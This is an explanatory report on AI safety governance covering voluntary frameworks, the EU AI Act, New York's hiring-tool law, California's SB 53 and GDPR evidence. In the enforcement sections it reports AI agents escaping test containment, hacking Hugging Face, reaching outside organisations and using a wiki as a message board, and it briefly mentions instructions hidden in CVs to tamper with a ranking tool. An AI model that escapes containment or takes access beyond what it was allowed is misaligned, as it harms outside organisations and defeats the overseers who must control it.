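The AI Safety Index is more recent and relies more on judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. The experts considered 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
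|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

These grades, from the Future of Life Institute, are more useful for comparing companies than for tracking change. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, so a small change between editions may mean little. The grades also cover much more than whether companies kept their promises. Z.ai and Alibaba avoided a failing grade for frameworks even though neither had published a framework, largely because the reviewers took Chinese regulation into account.

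The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system began eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

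A company can argue that pausing alone would achieve little, because less careful competitors would take the lead and the company would have less influence over the danger that remained. This argument supports a joint agreement to pause, with some means of checking it, better than it supports each company loosening its own pledge. If every developer waits for the others, nobody stops, and a promise to pause matters most when developers are racing each other.

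All twelve frameworks that METR studied allow for updates, so a company that rewrites a limit before reaching it has not formally broken its framework. But anyone who relied on the earlier limit has lost the protection it gave.

### Whether the commitments changed anything

The spread of safety frameworks is the clearest sign that a commitment made a difference. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that only three of the 16 original Seoul signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before the summit. Ten of the 16 now have one. Several companies published theirs in the week of the deadline, which suggests that the commitment was part of the reason.

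Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually without the Seoul commitments, which may mainly have led them to publish sooner. The EU had adopted the AI Act by the deadline, and customers and investors were asking more questions about safety as models improved. Newer versions of the frameworks are even weaker evidence that voluntary commitments work, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework.

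It is harder to tell whether the frameworks changed how companies develop and release models. Wan and colleagues note that several companies said they had needed safeguards to bring biological risks to an acceptable level before releasing a model. Frameworks are meant to produce such decisions, so these statements are better evidence than a published policy. However, they are the companies' own accounts, and the companies might have added the safeguards without a framework.

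Public evidence of testing before release is patchy. Wang and colleagues found that seven of the 16 White House signatories had shown that their own staff did red-teaming. In the 2025 transparency index, 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Companies gain customers by showing that a model is capable, while published results about its risks can be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

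Governments have also begun to ask for tests directly. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. OpenAI released the model to the public in July 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of concerns about their hacking abilities. These cases show that developers will hold back a model for testing, but they did so under government pressure, so it is unclear whether their earlier promises influenced them.

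## How does the EU AI Act make risk-based duties binding?

The EU AI Act attaches legal duties and fines to its risk classes, and a company that sells in the EU cannot opt out. By contrast, a company that weakens a voluntary pledge risks little more than its reputation. The duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, and national authorities will enforce most of them. The European Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models and has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

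### What the provider of a ranking tool must do before sale

Larkfield, which makes the ranking tool, must first set up a risk management process under Article 9 of the Act. The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse. These risks might include that older applicants are wrongly rejected, that recruiters read only the top ten applications, or that an employer uses the scores to decide whom to dismiss.

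Larkfield must then remove or reduce each risk through the tool's design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and give employers the information they need to use the tool safely. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand.

Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not set those thresholds, so Larkfield is the first to judge what counts as acceptable. An organisation that uses the voluntary NIST framework makes a similar judgement, but under the Act an authority can examine Larkfield's reasoning, reject it and order changes.

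Other articles require particular features and records:

| Requirement | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Checks that the training data represent the applicants, and looks for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describes the tool's design, data, tests and limits in a file that it keeps for ten years |
| Logging (Article 12) | Makes the tool record its operation automatically |
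| Instructions (Article 13) | Tells employers what the tool is for, how accurate it is and where it performs worse |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Lets recruiters interpret a ranking, disregard or reverse it, and stop the tool |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Achieves a suitable level of accuracy, and protects the tool from tampering, such as instructions to the software hidden in a CV |
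| Quality management (Article 17) | Writes procedures for design, testing, changes and incidents, and assigns responsibility for them |

Larkfield and the employers that use its tool share responsibility for human oversight. Larkfield must design the tool so that recruiters can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Employers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the tool. A recruiter with 20 seconds per application may still accept nearly every ranking, so an authority would need to examine both how Larkfield built the tool and how employers use it.

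With 60 employees, Larkfield can submit its technical documentation in a simplified form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler form of quality management that was previously limited to the very smallest.

### Who checks the tool

Before selling the tool, Larkfield carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider has to examine the tool. Larkfield verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks the technical documentation against them, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, which indicates compliance with EU product law, and registers the tool in an EU database.

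Some other high-risk systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Ranking tool, or another listed use outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system whose provider has not fully applied such standards | Usually a notified body |
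| AI in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

The last row has an exception, because some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards avoid an outside assessment. The European Union's legislators state in the recitals to the 2026 amendment that adding high-risk AI to a product does not remove this option. A system can therefore be classed as high-risk without an outside inspection, even in a physical product.

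Self-assessment is cheaper and avoids long queues for the few bodies qualified to assess AI. But Larkfield has money at stake in the result. A notified body would only partly solve this, because the provider chooses and pays it, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their pollution auditors. For hiring tools, the Act relies instead on the threat of inspection after sale.

### What happens after sale

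Larkfield must keep collecting evidence about how the tool performs when employers use it, and correct the tool if it no longer meets the requirements. Larkfield must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed. For a hiring tool, the most likely serious incident is a breach of anti-discrimination law.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that Larkfield planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. This allows regular updates, but gives Larkfield a reason to describe future changes as broadly as it can.

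Employers must follow Larkfield's instructions and tell applicants that they are using the tool. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects her. If an authority finds a problem, it can demand changes or take the tool off the market. It can do this even when the tool meets every formal requirement, if the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights.

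### How standards give a presumption of conformity

Much of the Act's wording is as open to interpretation as Article 10's "sufficiently representative". The tool's accuracy, for example, must be "appropriate", and a company cannot test for that until someone defines the word. Harmonised standards are supposed to make such terms specific. A standard might specify how to compare the ages of people in the training data with those of actual applicants, and what to do if they differ.

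If Larkfield follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the tool, but it has to show why following the standard was not enough. Larkfield may meet the requirements another way, but then it has to show that the tool complies. The presumption is limited to what the standard covers, so following a standard on data quality would not help Larkfield defend weak cybersecurity.

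The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Legislators did not settle the Act's final text until 2024, so the committees began work on requirements that were still changing. They also had to agree on questions that product standards rarely cover, such as how to measure a risk to fundamental rights. They missed the deadline, and the standards were still late when the high-risk duties were about to start.

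### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Council and the European Parliament rejected this plan in favour of fixed dates.

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. These duties, including Larkfield's, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

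Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent a slow standards committee from postponing the law indefinitely. The protection against delay matters because employees of regulated companies can sit on those committees. The new dates may also arrive before the standards do. The Commission could then write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as the standards, or providers could comply without standards or specifications.

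According to Orrick, the amendment also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and the EU's existing product laws. A manufacturer of medical devices, for example, would save time by following one set of standards, but the standards committees must agree on more before they can finish them.

The rules are looser for systems already on the market. If Larkfield lawfully sells its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, Cuatrecasas explains. A significant design change ends this exemption. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private employer could keep using an older tool indefinitely.

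The exemption rewards companies that launch early and then don't change their products. Larkfield might even postpone a redesign that would reduce bias, because the redesign would bring the tool under the Act. Competition limits this incentive, since few customers will keep buying software that never improves. Data protection and discrimination law also still apply to old tools.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

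The duties for general-purpose models began earlier, in August 2025, and had no harmonised standards either. Independent experts, with comments from companies and campaigners, drafted a code of practice that describes how providers can meet these duties in the meantime. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a chapter on safety and security that is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

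A provider can refuse to sign the code, but it still has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model has systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

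A provider that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the provider compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, infers from the first requests for information that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed or to comply with the code's three chapters by other means.

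Signing does not create the presumption that comes with a harmonised standard, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. But it does give the Commission a specific text to check. Signatories with the most advanced models must send the AI Office their safety framework and each update, and explain what changed and why. This would make it much harder for companies to hide from the regulator the kind of unannounced changes that Zhu found in their voluntary frameworks, although the public might still miss them.

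### Other voluntary parts of the Act

Under Article 95, the AI Office and member states are supposed to encourage codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk class. The maker of a spam filter could promise to follow some of the high-risk requirements, such as testing its data for bias, or to meet other goals, such as saving energy or making the software accessible to people with disabilities. A company or a trade association can write such a code. The Act sets no fine for breaking one, but a company that advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm promise in it may still violate EU consumer law.

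Another voluntary code describes how to meet a duty that is already binding. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the code's first list of signatories.

### Penalties

The Act sets maximum fines according to the type of breach. For most companies, the limit is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

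| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or supplying AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Breaking the high-risk duties or the transparency duties in Article 50 | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false, incomplete or misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaking the duties for general-purpose models, misleading the Commission about one, or refusing it access | €15 million or 3% |

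News reports sometimes confuse the Act's limits on fines. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions fines of up to 7 per cent after requests to AI companies about safety and copyright, but that limit applies only to banned practices.

Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits for breaches involving AI systems, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees. The rule protects a small company from ruin, but it can also weaken deterrence. Suppose Brackwell, Larkfield's careless competitor, has an annual turnover of €5 million:

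maximum fine = 3% × €5 million = €150,000

The maximum fine for Brackwell is less than €216,000, the low end of the 2021 estimate of first-year compliance costs. If Brackwell's costs were similar, it would save money in the first year by breaking the law, even if an authority was certain to catch it and impose the maximum fine. An order to stop selling the tool would deter Brackwell more, because it could lose all of its sales.

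### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use four main powers against providers of general-purpose models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can demand documents and information (Article 91), and it can test a model or appoint others to do so, with access from the provider (Article 92). It can order a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93), and it can impose fines (Article 101).

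Before issuing an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding. For example, a provider's voluntary promise to keep a model disconnected from the internet during tests could become a legal obligation.

The Commission normally starts with a simple request for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a further demand, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. A company can also be fined for a false or misleading reply.

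The AI Office also supervises some finished products. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would generally supervise both the tool and the model. If Larkfield built its tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the tool, and the AI Office would supervise only the model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system that the office supervises, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

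### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed this to Euractiv two days later. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked about copyright, sending questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Dunya News reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

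In the most serious cases, AI agents entered outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to the Euronews report relayed by Constantin, the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026, describes the questions the two companies had to answer. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and security. A panel of independent scientists that the Commission appointed in June contributed questions.

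The next step could be formal proceedings, which might open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December it had not announced any finding of a breach or any fine against a provider of a general-purpose model.

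The Act's duty to report serious incidents has had mixed results. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but a Commission spokesman would not say when it arrived, according to Cornelißen. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of the incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

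In another case, OpenAI filed no report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. The Commission acknowledged the failure to report, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The reporting duty already applied then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking it.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

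OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market. On this reading, a model's escape from a laboratory before release might breach other laws, such as those against hacking, but not the AI Act.

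The Commission replies that providers must manage systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the cases told Bloomberg the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A practical argument for the Commission's view is that a duty beginning only at release would not cover the period when developers know least about what a new model can do.

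The Commission's case is stronger if a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, because the provider's duties for that model continue during experiments. This may apply to part of the OpenAI case, since the models that hacked Hugging Face included the company's flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's case is weakest for a model that no customer ever used. A court may have to decide where the exemption ends between these two situations.

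Even a clear victory might not prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider facing a restriction can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their promises under the code of practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. Regulators could also specify the safeguards they may demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

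### Staff and national authorities

In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández says the office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. These staff have to supervise developers worldwide, and the 2026 amendment gave the office more AI systems to oversee. The amendment's recitals call on the Commission to provide enough staff and money, but the amount is decided in the EU's normal budget process.

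The office can get outside help. By September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos before the Commission could demand it. Such cooperation saves time, but the Commission's power to compel access matters more when a company wants to conceal something.

National authorities are further behind. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will supervise most high-risk systems, and to tell the Commission which one would be the single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of that contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission.

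There may also be too few notified bodies. To fill the gap, the 2026 amendment lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in those products begin. Bodies that want to continue after the period ends will need a designation under the AI Act itself.

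## Do binding rules change what developers do?

Binding rules have changed what companies do, but the best evidence comes from privacy law. After the GDPR began to apply in 2018, European firms cut the data they stored relative to similar American firms, and many apps disappeared from the market. Most AI laws are too new for such comparisons. Researchers studying them have mainly counted the documents companies publish, often without knowing how many the law required.

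### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched about 4.2 million Hugging Face cards for the AI Act's name, abbreviation and official number. These cards describe models, datasets and demonstration apps, and the search covered repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Two people checked the matches by hand and removed irrelevant ones, which left 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000. Four in five of these made a claim about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two.

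The 1,394 mentions of the Act do not show that almost everyone on the platform ignores it. Many repositories probably belong to students, hobbyists and others with few or no duties under the Act. A provider can also comply without mentioning the Act on its card, for example by publishing a training-data summary on its own website. Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and that summary. Nobody knows how many of the cards came from publishers with duties, and 1,394 mentions would be a high number for 3,000 such cards but a tiny one for 300,000.

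A mention is also weak evidence of compliance, because anyone can write that a model complies. One publisher claimed that its model was not a general-purpose model because its training took fewer than 10²³ operations. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Act's own definition contains no compute threshold.

Users of the platform have done little to police it. They alleged breaches of the Act in only 15 discussions. One user started ten of these, and others reported that user as a spammer in three cases.

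### Signatories of the EU code in a German benchmark

Signing the EU's code of practice seems to make little difference to how well developers document their models. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested language models for use in German public administration. They scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, and the other 21 averaged 26.3.

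| Type of information | Signatories | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Signatories documented their models better mainly on use and deployment. Their 18 models all came from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which sell access to models and need terms of use for commercial reasons anyway. Non-signatories included more research labs and developers that release model weights. These developers documented training and energy use better than signatories did, but still poorly.

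The comparison cannot show what effect signing the code had. Several of the signatories' models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out in 2024, before the code existed. Apertus 70B scored highest, with 38 points. Its developer, Swiss AI, counted as a non-signatory but had designed the model with the AI Act in mind. If non-signatories also respond to the Act, the two groups will score similarly even when the law is changing what developers do. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found a larger gap between signatories and others, but IBM's score accounted for most of it.

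### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has regulated tools like Larkfield's since 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit and applicants have received certain notices. An independent auditor must compare selection rates by sex and race every year, and the employer must post a summary online. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish that Larkfield's tool shortlists a minority group at half the rate of the majority and keep using it without breaking this law.

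In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked whether employers had published these audits and notices. In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. With some help from employers, the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
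|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them, so these low figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

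Suppose an employer gives Larkfield's score 50 per cent of the weight in its decisions, experience 30 per cent and an interview 20 per cent. The law applies because the score has more weight than any other factor. If the employer changes the weights to 40, 40 and 20, the law no longer applies, even though the software is the same and may lead to the same rejections. An applicant cannot see the weights, so she cannot tell whether an audit is missing because the law does not require one or because the employer has ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

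The study was also limited because the researchers drew most of the employers from those that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) also found few audits in a much longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, and the total of 116 covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, although not all of it falls under the law.

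### What the published audits left out

The audits that employers published were mostly favourable. In those that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths mark. In a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that mark, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. At least one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

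An employer can have a financial reason to hide a bad result. Fines under the law range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Publishing evidence of unequal treatment could expose the employer to a discrimination case that costs more. The law therefore encourages publication mainly by employers whose tools are fair.

A favourable ratio can also be misleading. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare how often members of each group score above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above it. The ratio is a perfect 1. But if recruiters read only the top 50 applications, and 35 of those come from men and 15 from women, the ratio that matters to applicants is much worse:

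(15 ÷ 500) ÷ (35 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.43

Gerchick and colleagues criticised the audits for using measures that do not match how employers use the tools. They also found that the data lacked many applicants' sex or race, and that the tools could often fail the four-fifths rule once the calculations allowed for those applicants.

### The comptroller's audit of enforcement

New York State's comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints, but its telephone hotline misdirected 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that staff told one caller to complain to the employer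 accused of breaking the law.

Officials also missed problems in documents they already had. The city's consumer department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They noted that the department had not used its own formal procedures or consulted the city's technology office. The review covered only companies that had published audits, so it could not show how many others should have done so.

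The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better training and technical advice, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, expect stricter enforcement. That seems likely for employers that publish an audit or are the subject of a complaint, but much less likely for those that publish nothing.

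### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, avoids New York's scope problem by using thresholds. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller companies above the compute threshold have lighter duties, including transparency reports and whistleblower protections.

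The largest developers must also send risk assessments to the state, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Companies can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents. They must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

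Most leading developers already had a framework, so the law's main change is to make the promises in those frameworks enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Many of the voluntary revisions that Zhu studied were published without reasons.

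Some companies responded by writing a second document for legal compliance and keeping their voluntary one. The AI news site TensorFeed reports that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The new documents are harder to weaken quietly, but keeping two allows a company to promise less in the legally enforceable one. For example, a company could promise in its voluntary policy to have every model tested by outsiders, but commit in its SB 53 framework only to considering it. If it then skipped an outside test, it would break its voluntary promise without breaching its SB 53 framework.

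The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch" compared with SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

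### Early tests of SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). OpenAI denied it. The group could not sue under SB 53 because only the state's attorney general can seek fines. It is also unclear how far a company must depart from its framework before a court would find a violation.

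The attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but OpenAI did not have to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. When companies do have to report an incident, they tell the state's emergency office rather than the public.

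California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its cover the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

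No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but they suggest that the state learned the number of incidents through an investigation rather than through SB 53's reporting system. A general law against misleading the public may also apply to voluntary promises that a company left out of its SB 53 framework.

### What the GDPR changed

The GDPR has a longer history. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare changes in data use at EU firms and similar US firms. It estimates that the GDPR led EU firms to store 26 per cent less data and do 15 per cent less data processing than they otherwise would have.

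This is evidence that the firms changed their practices, which a study of privacy policies could not provide. It does not show that they got rid of their most sensitive data or that fewer people came to harm.

The effect on tracking was more mixed. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) found that a company collecting data from travel websites could observe 12.5 per cent fewer consumers after the GDPR, but could follow the remaining consumers for longer. One reason is that some people who used to delete their cookies, and so kept reappearing as new visitors, now refused tracking altogether.

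Some changes that followed the GDPR did not last. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and their use of outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these companies by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the drop for advertising, the category that regulators had scrutinised most, persisted. This suggests that website owners responded to the risk of enforcement as well as to the text of the law.

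In some areas, companies changed their paperwork much more than their conduct. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) compared about two million Android apps from before and after the law took effect and found little change in tracking by outside companies. Consent banners spread across the web, but many did not give users a fair choice. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular UK websites that used common banner software and found that only 11.8 per cent met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from European law. In a separate experiment, removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points.

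### Costs, and products that disappeared

The GDPR also had large drawbacks. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that the GDPR would eventually reduce both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

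The fall in new apps may matter more than the loss of existing ones, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. Some of the apps that left the store had probably attracted few users, or had made money from data in ways the law was meant to stop. The GDPR affected developers worldwide at the same time, so the study had no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes, including Google's own rules for its store, could explain part of the fall in new apps. The estimate of consumers' losses also leaves out the value of better privacy.

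Other studies found smaller but still substantial costs. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR had the same effect on firms as a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) found that recorded page views and online sales from EU users fell by about 12 per cent at 1,084 firms. Part of that fall reflects visits the firms could no longer record because users had refused consent, so the actual loss of business was smaller.

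Large companies may bear such costs more easily. Johnson and colleagues found that websites were more likely to drop small technology suppliers than large ones. As a result, the market became 17 per cent more concentrated at first, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Regulating an industry can therefore strengthen its largest companies, at least for a time.

The GDPR has also delayed or interrupted AI products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding more information about its use of data, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard that June, after Ireland's regulator said it had not received enough information, and released it in July.

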